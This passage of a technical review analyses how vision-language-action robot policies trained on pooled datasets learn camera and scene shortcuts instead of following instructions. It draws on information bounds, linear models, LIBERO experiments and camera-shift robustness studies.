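The last column is more useful for someone who wants a policy to use its instructions. It is 0 for the sub-datasets with sixteen views and one task, even though their normalized score matches that of the sub-datasets with four views and four tasks.

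By the audit's count, OXE has enough distinct instructions that specifying one takes up to 17.5 bits. Many of its sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, so once the image identifies one of these, at most 3.2 bits remain. The objects on the table can remove much of the remaining uncertainty. Lian and colleagues argue that operators usually repeat one task in a fixed scene, so seeing a cabinet almost always implies an instruction to open it.

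Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, trace the problem to a different imbalance. A demonstration with *T* frames has *T* images and *T* actions but only one instruction, so images and actions are far more varied than language. They argue that this pushes the model towards visual shortcuts. The number of frames is not enough on its own, because a thousand identical frames with two equally likely instructions would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the task in each frame. But the frames of a real recording differ. Suppose a demonstration lasts 100 frames and the arm is visibly heading for the drawer after the tenth. From then on the image reveals the task, even in a scene with several possible tasks. Reading the instruction could save up to 1 bit in each of the first ten frames and nothing afterwards, an average of at most 0.1 bits per frame. When the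 robot is in use, however, those first frames determine what it does.

### Training without any instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instruction hidden to test how well it could perform tasks from the image alone. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, they compared it with the same kind of model trained with the instruction visible.

| LIBERO task set | Success without instruction | Success with instruction |
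|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene corresponds to one task. In the Goal set, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer appears with several instructions, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Consistent with the bound, the model can do without the instruction when the image identifies the task, but fails without it otherwise. On 24 simulated household tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the model without instructions reached 44.6%, against 47.8% for the normal model.

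These results show that the image is often enough to complete a task, but not that the normally trained model ignores its instruction. A model may use both the image and the instruction even when the image alone would be enough. The Goal result shows that the normal model uses the instruction when the task requires it.

Lian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real recordings from Bridge and Google's RT-1 robot, both part of OXE. The final action loss was 0.13 for the model trained without instructions and 0.08 for the full model. They call the two losses comparable and take this as a sign that visual shortcuts also occur in varied data. But the first loss is about 60% higher, which could equally mean that the instruction still carried useful information. In SimplerEnv, which simulates scenes from such recordings, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, while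 their normally trained baseline averaged 55.2% on four tasks. If normal training on this data had produced a policy that acts on the image alone, the two models should have done about equally badly.

### Why an available cue need not be used

Lian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the bound than it supports. They write the ideal policy with Bayes' rule,

π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) *p*(*a* | *v*) / *p*(ℓ | *v*).

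When the image determines the instruction, *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) and *p*(ℓ | *v*) are nearly equal and cancel, leaving *p*(*a* | *v*), a policy that depends only on the image. They conclude that the model effectively ignores the instruction.

The cancellation is correct for every pair of image and instruction in the data, but the swapped pairs do not occur there. For a left-hand view with the instruction to lift the cup, the formula divides zero by zero, and the data does not constrain what the policy should do. On the training data, the instruction rule and the camera rule both reduce to *p*(*a* | *v*) and have zero conditional information. They differ only in the swapped tests, which the formula does not cover.

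The propositions on fragmentation have the same gap. Mutual information between view and task is a property of the dataset, and in the drawer-and-cup data the instruction predicts the task just as well as the view does. Mutual information alone therefore gives no reason to expect the policy to learn one rule over the other. Which rule it learns depends on how the training algorithm chooses among rules that fit the data equally well.

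### When the larger difference wins

Xing and colleagues try to close this gap with a linear model. It predicts an action as a weighted sum of the task factor and the irrelevant factor, such as the camera angle, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Both weights start at 0, so the size of each weight's first adjustment is proportional to the covariance between its factor and the correct action. That covariance grows with the scale of the factor. If the sub-datasets lie *t* times as far apart on the camera factor, the first adjustment to the camera's weight is about *t* times as large.

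A numerical version makes the consequence visible. Let the correct action be +1 for the drawer and −1 for the cup. The instruction *u* is +1 or −1 accordingly. The camera factor *v* is +*d* for the left and −*d* for the right, and it always agrees with the instruction in training. Starting from zero, training increases the two weights in the ratio 1 to *d* and stops when the error is 0, at weights of 1/(1 + *d*²) for the instruction and *d*/(1 + *d*²) for the camera. In a swapped test, with the drawer instruction and the right-hand camera, the model predicts

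(1 − *d*²) / (1 + *d*²).

With *d* = 5 this is −0.92, so the model goes for the cup, following the camera cue. With *d* = 0.2 it is +0.92, and the model follows the instruction. At *d* = 1 it is 0. All three models fit the training data perfectly, and only the scale of the camera factor determines which rule they learn. OXE has larger gaps in images than in text, so it would correspond to the model with *d* = 5. This is why Xing and colleagues suspect that policies learn the visual differences first.

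The argument assumes that the cue always agrees with the task, which is rarely true in a real dataset. With *d* = 5 again but the counterexample's frequencies, view and task agree in 82% of recordings, and the only weights that give zero error rely entirely on the instruction. Training first reduces the error along the direction that the camera dominates, and at that stage the swapped test gives about −0.63. The result then moves towards +1, roughly 44 times more slowly. A linear model trained on squared error for long enough would drop the shortcut, so in this setting the larger factor's early advantage lasts only if training stops early.

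The outcome is worse with cross-entropy, the loss used to train models that choose among separate options, as RT-1 does with its bins. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a two-way choice in which one feature always gives the right answer. A second feature, the shortcut, agrees with the answer in only 90% of the training examples but is ten times as large. The other 298 numbers in each example are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time. The model got every training example right, and its training loss fell to around one billionth. Its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, although the perfect feature alone would have given 100%.

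This happens because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, even after every answer is right. Over time, gradient training on such data approaches the solution with the largest margin for a given total size of weights, where the margin is how far an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to give a wide margin. The model gets the examples that contradict the shortcut right by memorising their noise. On the test data, the model got about 90% of the examples right when the shortcut agreed with the answer and about 30% when it did not.

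Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data, the model has enough noise features to memorise them, and the shortcut is large enough. It can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so excess parameters are not the cause. They also prove that a linear model with fewer weights than training examples relies only on the perfect feature if it has the same margin on every example. Squared error pushes towards equal margins because it penalises overconfident answers too, which is why the linear model trained on it eventually recovers from an imperfect cue.

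RT-1 and other policies that choose among bins are closer to the setting Puli and colleagues analysed, while π0 generates continuous movements with a squared-error objective. If the results for linear models carried over, policies that choose among bins would be more likely to keep an imperfect shortcut through long training. Both kinds of policy would be misled if the camera view perfectly predicted the task in the training data.

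It is unclear how well the linear model's results carry over to deep policies. A deep network rescales its features in every layer, so a distance measured with DINOv2 or CLIP may not match the scale of the same difference inside a policy. Xing and colleagues also compare image distances from one pair of networks with text distances from another pair, and the two scales may not be comparable. The linear model supports their expectation that visual differences outweigh textual ones, but it cannot be used to predict how large the visual gap in a dataset must be before a given policy relies on the shortcut.

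What a policy learns also depends on its weights at the start of training. The linear model in the drawer-and-cup example began with both weights at 0. If it had begun with a weight of 1 on the instruction and 0 on the camera, its error would have been 0 from the start, training would have changed nothing, and it would have passed the swapped test for any value of *d*. A policy trained from scratch doesn't begin with weights that already follow the instruction. A VLA starts with a model that already understands language, but Xu and colleagues note that the part that produces the actions usually starts from scratch, so the VLA still has to learn the link from words to movements from the robot data.

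## Simulation experiments that tie camera angle to task on purpose

The linear model gives a reason to expect shortcuts, but deep networks may behave differently. Xing and colleagues therefore built small pooled datasets in a simulator, deliberately linking camera angle to task in each, and trained three kinds of policy on them. The simulator let them change one property of the data while keeping the rest fixed, which is not possible in OXE. For example, they could widen a sub-dataset's range of camera angles and see whether the trained policy stopped using camera angle to choose its task.

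### Ten starting places for a bowl

The experiments use LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark in which a simulated Franka arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ only in where the bowl starts, such as in the top drawer of a cabinet or on a shelf, and each instruction names that place. The original scenes contain two bowls, and Xing and colleagues removed one, partly so that a policy without language input would still have a well-defined task.

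The experiments split the tasks between two sub-datasets, A and B, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of starting places. With one task in each, the setup matches the earlier drawer-and-cup example. Each task has 200 demonstrations, made by rendering each of its 50 LIBERO recordings from four random angles in the sub-dataset's range. All four versions show the same movement, and the actions are changes in the gripper's pose, so the correct action values do not depend on the camera and, unlike in OXE, always have the same meaning.

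Each trained policy was tested on both swapped pairings, with B's starting places seen from A's camera angles and A's starting places seen from B's. The reported success rate is the average of the two.

Because there is only one bowl, a policy that takes the shortcut reaches for a place where there is no bowl. But a policy could pass the swapped tests by finding the bowl in the image, without using the instruction. These experiments therefore show whether the camera angle overrides the visible bowl and the instruction together. The real-arm test with two bags was a stricter check of whether the policy used the instruction, because the image alone did not show which bag to fetch.

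### The three policies

Diffusion Policy works from images alone. It processes the last two frames with a small image network and turns random noise into a movement in several steps. MiniVLA is a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters that selects movements from a fixed set of codes, much as RT-1 selects bins. Xing and colleagues trained both from scratch, which for MiniVLA presumably means without earlier training on robot data.

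The third policy, π0, had already been trained on large robot datasets. The researchers included it to test whether a strong policy with that much experience would still learn a shortcut from new data. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

### Telling a wrong task from a failed one

Success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that reaches for an empty drawer from one that finds the bowl but drops it, because both fail. People therefore watched a video of every test trial and scored it. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly ignored the instruction and did what the training data paired with that camera angle, and 0 if it tried to do the instructed task, even if it failed. Unclear behaviour scored 0.5, for example when the arm hesitated or headed for a point midway between the two places. The shortcut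 degree is the average score over all trials.

Suppose that in ten swapped trials a policy's arm goes to the empty drawer six times, hovers between the two places twice, and reaches for the bowl but drops it twice. The policy's success rate is 0 and its shortcut degree is 0.7. A policy that drops the bowl all ten times also has a success rate of 0, but its shortcut degree is 0. The first policy needs data that breaks the link between camera and place, while the second mostly needs practice handling the bowl.

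A shortcut degree of 0.5 could mean that the robot took the shortcut in half the trials or that every trial was ambiguous. Xing and colleagues do not report whether the raters knew which policy they were watching, or how often two raters would agree. The scoring rules also refer to the instruction, which Diffusion Policy never receives, so for that policy the raters presumably judged whether the arm reached for the bowl.

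### What weakened the shortcut

Xing and colleagues varied four properties of the training data: the width of each range of camera angles (viewpoint diversity), the distance between the centres of the two ranges (viewpoint disparity), the number of starting places in each sub-dataset (one to five), and the layout of those places on the table.

When the camera ranges were narrow or their centres were far apart, all three policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded in a swapped test. As the ranges widened or the centres moved closer together, the shortcut degree fell and some swapped trials succeeded. Fine-tuned π0 followed the same pattern, so its earlier training on robot data did not prevent the shortcut.

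The diversity result has two possible explanations, because widening the ranges around fixed centres also narrows the gap between the ranges. The policy might do better because the camera angle has become a less convenient cue, or because the test is closer to something it has seen. In a hypothetical case with ranges centred at 20° and 60° and extending 5° to either side, a swapped test at 20° is 35° from the nearest angle at which the policy saw that task in training. If the ranges extend 15° to either side, the distance is 25°. Widening the ranges outward while keeping the gap constant would separate the two explanations.

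More starting places also reduced the shortcut in the two policies that read instructions. This may be because the camera angle determines the task completely when each sub-dataset has one starting place. With five, it leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty by the previous section's measure, and the policy has to resolve that from the bowl or the instruction. The extra data may also have helped, since at 200 demonstrations per task the training set grew from 400 to 2,000 demonstrations as the number of places rose from one to five.

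The two layouts used all ten places, five in each sub-dataset. One layout put A's and B's places in separate parts of the table, and the other interspersed them. Interspersing them reduced the shortcut. The linear model would have predicted the opposite, since moving the two groups of places further apart makes the task a larger feature relative to the camera. Xing and colleagues also advise allowing somewhat larger gaps in task-relevant factors than in irrelevant ones. Coverage is a likely explanation, because a swapped test with separate layouts sends the arm to a part of the table where it has never worked under that camera angle, while with interspersed places it has already worked on every side of the new place under that angle.

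Diffusion Policy was the exception, because more starting places did not reduce its shortcut. Xing and colleagues suggest that without an instruction the policy struggles to tell which parts of the image matter. It might have used the camera to choose a group of places and the bowl's position to choose among the five, a rule that fits every training recording. But Diffusion Policy also differs from the other two in size, image network and starting weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of language. Adding an instruction input to the same policy would have given a cleaner comparison.

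As the data improved, the shortcut degree consistently fell before the success rate rose. In between, the robot no longer went to the place associated with the camera angle but could not yet put the bowl on the plate. Success rates alone would not show this improvement.

### Ten camera angles for ten tasks

Xing and colleagues also found a case where adding camera angles hurt performance. They first used two angles, each shared by five tasks, then gave each of the ten tasks its own angle. MiniVLA's success rate in the swapped tests fell to zero, even though the test positions and angles were the same as before.

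The formula from Proposition 3.1 would have predicted an improvement, because it counts the added angles as variety. For ten equally common tasks, the figures are:

| | Two angles, five tasks each | Ten angles, one task each |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the formula 4/(*C* + 4) | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Actual normalized score | 0.46 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the task after seeing the view (bits) | 2.3 | 0 |

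A laboratory that moved its camera each time it began a new task would create the same link between camera angle and task, and counting the angles would make its dataset look five times as varied.

### How far the planted link resembles a real pool

Each comparison used the same simulator, arm and source of recordings throughout. The experiments are therefore good evidence, which the audit of OXE could not provide, that the pairing of views and places can cause a policy to choose its task from the camera view, and that changing the pairing can stop it.

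The experiments provide less evidence about how often policies take the camera shortcut. Xing and colleagues chose the centres and widths of the camera ranges to find the region where each policy switches between following the task and following the camera. This is a sensible way to show that a switch exists, but it makes the data properties seem to matter more than they would across a wider range of settings, where a policy might take the shortcut in almost all of them or almost none. Laboratories also can't use the angle at which a policy switches as a threshold for their own cameras.

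They also used different settings for each policy and warn that the scores are not comparable across models. If π0 had a lower shortcut degree than MiniVLA, it could be because π0 was tested with an easier range of angles. The experiments therefore cannot show whether pretraining makes a policy more resistant to shortcuts, or whether policies that select from a fixed set of codes keep shortcuts longer than policies that generate continuous movements, as the results for linear models would suggest.

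In these datasets, only the camera angle was deliberately tied to the task, and each range of angles always went with the same starting positions for the bowl. A real pool has dozens of sub-datasets of unequal size, and the room, robot, lighting and objects all change between them. Each of these cues might predict the task less reliably than the camera did here, which should make the shortcut weaker. Together, though, they might identify a sub-dataset more reliably than any one camera angle could. The tasks in a real pool also differ by more than where a bowl starts, so the instruction and the objects give the policy more information about which task to do.

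### Which variety helped in other datasets

Two other groups varied the contents of robot datasets to find out which data is worth collecting. In *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025) generated almost a million simulated demonstrations from about 500 human ones. They cut each recording into segments, such as grasping a bowl, and adapted them to new positions, textures and camera angles. The dataset imitates eight laboratories whose rooms look different.

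Their basic experiment combined 10 demonstrations of a target task, opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it, with 1,000 demonstrations from elsewhere. Each source supplied half of every training batch. The extra data differed from the target in only one factor. They then tested whether adding variety in some factor made up for the mismatch. The table gives success rates in percent, and "narrow" means the extra data had little variety in any factor.

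| Factor that did not match | Target data only | Narrow extra data | Varied camera angles | Varied object textures | Varied table textures | Varied object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 17 | 43 | 90 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Object texture | 30 | 93 | 97 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Table texture | 43 | 67 | 80 | 63 | 83 | 70 |
| Object position | 10 | 27 | 47 | 33 | 27 | 57 |

Varied camera angles raised success from 43% to 90% when the target's angle was missing from the extra data. Varied object positions helped most when positions did not match. A mismatch in object texture hardly mattered, since success was already 93% with narrow data. Each figure is the best result among several checkpoints of the same run, measured over 30 trials, with a standard error of up to about 9 percentage points. The gains from varying the mismatched factor are large enough to trust for camera angle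 and object position, but a difference such as 67% against 80% could be due to chance.

These results agree with the LIBERO experiments on camera angles and object positions, but they concern a different failure. The extra data showed the same task as the target data, so no camera angle was associated with a different task. Saxena and colleagues measured only success, and a low success rate here means that a skill did not carry over to a new view. Texture was unimportant in their experiments when it predicted nothing about the task, but a policy could still learn a texture shortcut from a pool in which every red object is lifted and every blue one is pushed.

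They repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm, this time drawing the extra data from DROID. On six tasks, training on the 20 to 50 target demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 40%. Adding all of DROID gave 0% on every task. Adding only the DROID recordings with the relevant object or skill gave 37%, and restricting those further to recordings with similar camera angles gave 63%. Matching object positions instead gave 59%, and matching object colours 45%. Saxena and colleagues think that the full dataset taught the policy movements and features that the target tasks did not need. Their policy was small, with the same type of image network as the Diffusion Policy in the LIBERO tests, so a larger model might have coped better. The developers of OpenVLA, a much larger policy, also got better results after removing DROID from their training data, according to *Is Diversity All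 You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*

In that paper, Shi, Chen and colleagues found that broad pretraining data worked better than task-relevant data. They drew three equal-sized samples from AgiBot World, which has only one type of robot. They pretrained a policy called GO-1 on each sample, then fine-tuned it on four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partly completed tasks.

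| Sample used for pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| All recordings from a random 10% of scenes | 0.33 |
| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the four test tasks | 0.36 |
| A random 10% of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample did best, although a smaller share of its recordings contained the skills that the four tasks needed (59.2%, against 71.1% for the relevant-tasks sample). When the team added distracting objects to the test scene, the broad sample led the few-scenes sample by 0.13 and the relevant-tasks sample by 0.09. With new objects and surroundings, the leads were 0.13 and 0.08. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety in scenes matters more than variety in skills. But the samples do not fully separate scene variety from skill variety, because dropping 90% of the scenes probably also drops the tasks that people recorded only there.

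This seems to contradict Saxena and colleagues, whose policies did much better with a small relevant selection than with everything. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Shi and colleagues kept the sample size constant, whereas the selections from DROID were much smaller than the full dataset. Shi and colleagues also trained in two stages, so the broad data and the target data were never mixed in the same batch. Most importantly for camera cues, AgiBot's cameras sit in the same places on every robot, while DROID's differ from one recording to the next. Selecting relevant data in the DROID experiment largely meant matching the camera, and in AgiBot World the cameras already matched.

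The result on scenes is also compatible with MiniVLA's collapse when every task had its own camera angle. Taking a random share of every task keeps whatever overlap between scenes and tasks the original collection had, whereas Xing and colleagues removed that overlap on purpose. Shi and colleagues did not run swapped tests. Their test scenes changed the surroundings but not the task, and the task is easy to guess from a table with a pair of shorts on it, so a policy that inferred the task from the scene could have scored well.

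Their other two comparisons concern variety that pooled datasets are supposed to supply. They compared two versions of RDT, a policy for two-armed robots, one pretrained on OXE and the other on AgiBot World. On a simulated Franka arm, which appears in OXE but not in AgiBot World, the OXE version was slightly better after fine-tuning on 125 demonstrations per task. The two performed equally at 250, and the AgiBot version was better with more. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot version averaged 0.43 and the OXE version 0.38. Pretraining on many robots was therefore not necessary for adapting to a new one, which fits Xing and colleagues' advice to hold some factors fixed. But the two collections also differ in recording quality and tasks, so the comparison does not establish that fragmentation held the OXE version back.

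Two operators may move an arm along the same path at different speeds, so the training data pair the same image with two different correct actions. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed for each image and rescaled the recordings to match. GO-1's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as it gained from two and a half times as much pretraining data. Varying the camera, by contrast, changes the image but not the movement. A policy can learn to ignore camera angle if the same task appears from many angles, but it cannot infer from an image how fast a particular operator moved.

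## What policies trained on real pooled data do

The LIBERO experiments show that a policy can learn to choose its task from the camera view when researchers arrange the data that way. In OXE, the links between cues and tasks are unplanned, and the training data contains dozens of partial cues at once. The most direct evidence about policies trained on OXE is a simulated test in which three of them carried out the wrong task. Other groups have hidden the instruction during training or moved the camera after training. Success rates fall sharply in some of those tests, but a robot can also fail while attempting the right task.

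### A spoon, a towel and a coke can

Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on OXE, using SIMPLER, which simulates scenes from two OXE sub-datasets, Bridge and the recordings of Google's RT-1 robot. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge, all three policies consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in the RT-1 sub-dataset.

The written account omits the names of the three policies and the number of trials. It leaves the scene implicit, although the example only makes sense if the robot was in an RT-1 scene. It also doesn't specify whether a spoon and a towel were within reach. If they weren't, no policy could have obeyed, and picking up the can would be a less serious error than if the spoon had been lying next to it. Nor does the account give the same three policies' success rate on the spoon task in a Bridge scene. That rate would have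 helped show whether this was goal misgeneralization, which, as Shah and colleagues define it, requires that a policy be capable of the intended task.

Still, a policy that could not make sense of the simulated images would probably have missed the objects or hovered above them. These policies instead completed a task from the sub-dataset that the scene imitates. All three made the same mistake, so a quirk of one training run is also an unlikely cause.

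The policies had trained on photographs of real scenes, so the simulator's images were new to them. Xing and colleagues removed that difficulty in a later test by fine-tuning π0 on 242 successful recordings made inside SIMPLER, 116 from RT-1 scenes and 126 from Bridge scenes. In the swapped tests, π0's shortcut degree was 1.0, meaning the raters saw a clear shortcut in every trial. The failure can therefore occur without unfamiliar images. But the recordings again paired each scene with its own tasks, so the fine-tuning alone could have taught π0 the shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence of what π0 had learned from its earlier, much larger training data.

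Pooling these two sub-datasets does not always produce the coke-can failure. RT-2-X, the version of RT-2 that O'Neill and colleagues trained on the pooled data, succeeded 75.8% of the time on Google's robot with skills from Bridge. That test also paired an instruction from Bridge with a robot from the RT-1 data. RT-2-X was a very large model, about half of its training data came from the web, and the trials took place on a real robot, so several differences could explain the better result. O'Neill and colleagues counted only successes, so the robot may also have done a different task in some of the failed trials.

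### Several cues that change together

An RT-1 scene differs from a Bridge scene in the robot, the camera position, the background and usually the objects. In the coke-can test, all of these matched the RT-1 tasks, and only the instruction matched Bridge. The test shows that the policy followed the scene over the instruction, but not which features of the scene it relied on. To find out, Xing and colleagues recommend counterfactual tests, in which a researcher changes one feature and checks whether the behaviour changes.

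A simulator makes such tests possible in principle. Suppose the spoon, the towel and the can lie on the table, and the instruction is always the one about the spoon. The researcher starts with the RT-1 scene and replaces only the camera position with Bridge's, then only the background, then only the robot. If the arm starts reaching for the spoon when only the camera position changes, the policy was using that position as a cue to the task.

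Changing one cue at a time can still miss a shortcut. A policy might treat a scene as RT-1's whenever at least two of the three cues match. Replacing any single cue would leave two in place, so the robot would pick up the can every time, and the researcher might conclude that none of the three matters. Only replacing them in pairs would reveal the rule. Three cues with two versions each give eight combinations, which are manageable to test in simulation but slow to test on real robots.

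The robot's body is the hardest cue to isolate. A policy trained on OXE has to infer the control convention from the image, because the sub-datasets use different ones. If a researcher puts Bridge's arm into the RT-1 scene, the policy may choose the right task and still move wrongly because it inferred the wrong convention. It is probably cleaner to keep Google's robot and the can but use Bridge's room and camera. If the policy still picks up the can, it is responding to either the robot's body or the can.

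The can itself may be a cue. Wanna and colleagues found that the RT-1 commands pair certain objects with certain verbs, so a policy could have learned to pick up a can whenever it sees one. Placing a can beside the spoon and towel on Bridge's table, with Bridge's own robot, would test for this. If the robot picked up the can there too, the laboratory's camera and furniture would not be the cause, and varying them across the dataset would not help.

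### Models that never saw an instruction

Lian and colleagues trained models without instructions to test how much of the task a policy could work out from images. These models came close to normally trained ones on RoboCasa (44.6% against 47.8%) and on three of the four LIBERO task sets. In one RoboCasa task, the robot must put a can in a drawer and close it, and the model attempted this without an instruction, based on what it saw.

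Lian and colleagues call this an "illusion of instruction following", which is a fair description of the benchmark. If a model that has never seen an instruction scores nearly as well as one that has, a high score on RoboCasa is not evidence that a policy follows instructions.

On the LIBERO Goal set, the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. Each LIBERO set contains ten tasks, and those in the Goal set share one arrangement of objects. A skilled policy that does not know which task is wanted would therefore succeed about one time in ten, whether it always did the same task or picked at random. The same kind of model scored between 86% and 99.6% on the other sets, so it did not lack skill. Lian and colleagues report only success rates, but the most likely explanation is that in most Goal trials the robot competently did a different task from the one being tested.

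The instruction-free model's near-0% score in SimplerEnv needs a different explanation, because the scenes are not ambiguous. The four tasks are to put a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, a green cube on a yellow one and an eggplant in a yellow basket, and a person shown the objects could guess each task. The model had trained on real recordings from Bridge and the RT-1 robot, and Lian and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate its actions with details such as lighting or background, which look different in simulation. The normally trained model had the same images available and averaged 55.2%, so it must have learned more than those associations.

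That 55.2% is compatible with the coke-can result. Lian and colleagues tested each instruction in the scene where it belongs, so image and instruction agreed. A policy might use the instruction to help find the spoon on Bridge's table and still pick up a can when given the same instruction in RT-1's surroundings.

Training loss is weaker evidence. The final action loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, but this gap probably understates how much the instruction helped. Lian and colleagues' model is trained to reduce squared error, some of which is unavoidable because operators do the same task in different ways. If, say, 0.05 of the 0.08 came from such variation, hiding the instruction would have more than doubled the avoidable error, from 0.03 to 0.08. The loss is also averaged over many later frames that reveal the task without the instruction, so a small difference in the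 average could hide a large one at the moment when the robot chooses its task.

### What happens when only the camera moves

Success drops sharply when cameras move, which might look like the best evidence for shortcuts outside datasets where they were planted. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that camera changes cut success from over 90% to below 30% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras and other visual changes. In the paper's own tests on LIBERO, the average success rate of π0.5 fell from 92.4% with a small shift of the main camera to 45.0% with a large one, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, fell from 85.2% to 46.2%. The policies were even more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera, and the paper found that moving it by 3 cm can halve the success rate.

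These policies, however, had little opportunity to learn a camera shortcut. Heo and colleagues trained both on LIBERO recordings that all used the same camera position, so the policies could not use it to tell tasks apart. π0.5 had also learned from other robot data, in which camera position might have been linked to the task, but it learned the LIBERO tasks from a fixed camera.

In a swapped test, a policy with a shortcut has a specific wrong task to carry out. The new positions did not appear in training, so they were not linked to any task. A policy that fails at a new position may have a shortcut or may have trouble with an unfamiliar view.

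Success rates (in percent) on the separate LIBERO sets give some further evidence, since only the Goal set requires the instruction.

| LIBERO task set | Instruction needed to identify the task? | π0.5, small shift | π0.5, large shift | OpenVLA-OFT, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | no | 97.6 | 48.2 | 91.0 |
| Object | no | 97.6 | 68.8 | 15.4 |
| Long | no | 85.6 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Goal | yes | 88.8 | 48.4 | 68.0 |

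Both policies evidently still used the instruction in many trials after the camera was moved. On the Goal set, π0.5 completed the instructed task almost half the time, and OpenVLA-OFT did so 68% of the time. If moving the camera had made a policy disregard its instruction, its Goal score should have fallen close to 10%, the largest drop of any set. π0.5 lost 40 points on Goal, fewer than on Spatial or Long.

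The OpenVLA-OFT column could reflect another kind of shortcut. The policy may have recognised tasks by the overall look of the scene, which the new camera disturbed. It collapsed on Object and Long, where the scene gives the task away, and held up on Goal, where it had to learn from the instruction. But it scored 91% on Spatial, where the scene also gives the task away, and π0.5 does not follow the pattern. The sets also differ in their movements and objects, which could affect the scores. Long, for example, consists of tasks with many steps, so small errors in aim have more chances to spoil a trial.

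### Misaligned spatial perception

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not involve the choice of task. They divide a VLA into an image encoder, which works out where things are and how they are arranged, and the language model and movement generator, which combine this information with the instruction. They call the first role spatial modelling and the second physical modelling. Moving the camera changes the arrangement of the picture but not the task or the movements needed, so they argue that the encoder passes on distorted positions while the rest of the policy remains competent.

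To test this, they froze π0.5 and added a correction between the two parts. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of 2,048 numbers, *F*. The correction scales and shifts every number:

*F̂* = (1 + γ) ⊙ *F* + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Both γ and β contain 2,048 numbers, so the correction has 4,096 parameters, compared with 467 million in the usual method of fine-tuning this policy. The same γ and β apply to every patch, whatever the task. Li and colleagues trained them on one demonstration of each task from the new camera.

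A small correction raised the average success rate with new cameras from 48.5% to about 87%. Adapting the encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, gave 90.8%, and standard fine-tuning gave 90.3%. A correction this small cannot teach a policy ten new movements, so the frozen part must already have been able to do the tasks.

The success of the scale-and-shift correction does not prove that the fault lies in the encoder, because the usual fine-tuning changes far more of the policy and works as well. A stricter test would apply an equally small correction elsewhere, such as in the part that generates movements. The closest test in the paper adds learned inputs alongside the image and text. With 131,000 parameters, this method averaged 75.1% over changes in camera, lighting, texture and image noise, compared with 90.5% for the scale-and-shift correction. Li and colleagues describe 75.1% as a modest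 improvement, but they also report that π0.5 scored 83.6% with no adaptation.

Heo and colleagues' method supports the same explanation without training the policy. A separate model takes the images from the moved camera and generates, about 30 times a second, what the original camera would have seen. Heo and colleagues first had to adapt this model to simulated scenes, using images without robot actions. The frozen π0.5 then acts on the generated images. Its success rate averaged 94.5% across three sizes of camera shift and was 92.5% at the largest. The policy's knowledge of the tasks had therefore survived the camera change.

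In a pooled dataset, neither repair would distinguish poor spatial perception from a camera shortcut. Suppose that, in the drawer-and-cup example, a policy that follows the camera rule receives a left-hand image and an instruction to lift the cup. If a model converts the image to the right-hand view, where all the cup recordings came from, the policy lifts the cup, but it is still using the camera and ignoring the instruction. The scale-and-shift correction might have a similar effect by moving the features of left-hand images towards those of right-hand ones. Its training data would also break the link between camera and task, since it shows every task from the new camera. This ambiguity hardly arises in LIBERO, because the original camera was the same for all tasks and restoring its view does not indicate which one to do.

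Changes other than camera position had little effect. Without any adaptation, π0.5 scored 96.2% under new lighting, 96.0% with new textures and 93.5% with image noise. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, too, generalist policies were usually more sensitive to the camera and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background texture. The spatial explanation accounts for this because lighting and texture don't change where objects are.

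The finding does not rule out the background as a spurious task cue, because the new textures in these tests had not previously appeared with a different task. If one laboratory's wooden bench always appears with drawers in the pool and another's white table always appears with cups, a policy might work on a green table absent from the pool but still reach for a drawer when the wooden bench is in view.

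### The wrong task or a failed attempt at the right one

A robot's behavior in failed trials distinguishes poor spatial perception from a learned shortcut better than its success rate does. A policy with poor spatial perception tries to do the instructed task and misses, while a policy with a shortcut carries out, often skilfully, a task that the training data paired with that view or scene. The shortcut degree measures this difference.

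| Behaviour in the failed trial | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reaches for the spoon and closes the gripper beside it | Poor spatial perception |
| Picks up the can and stops, as in the RT-1 recordings | Shortcut |
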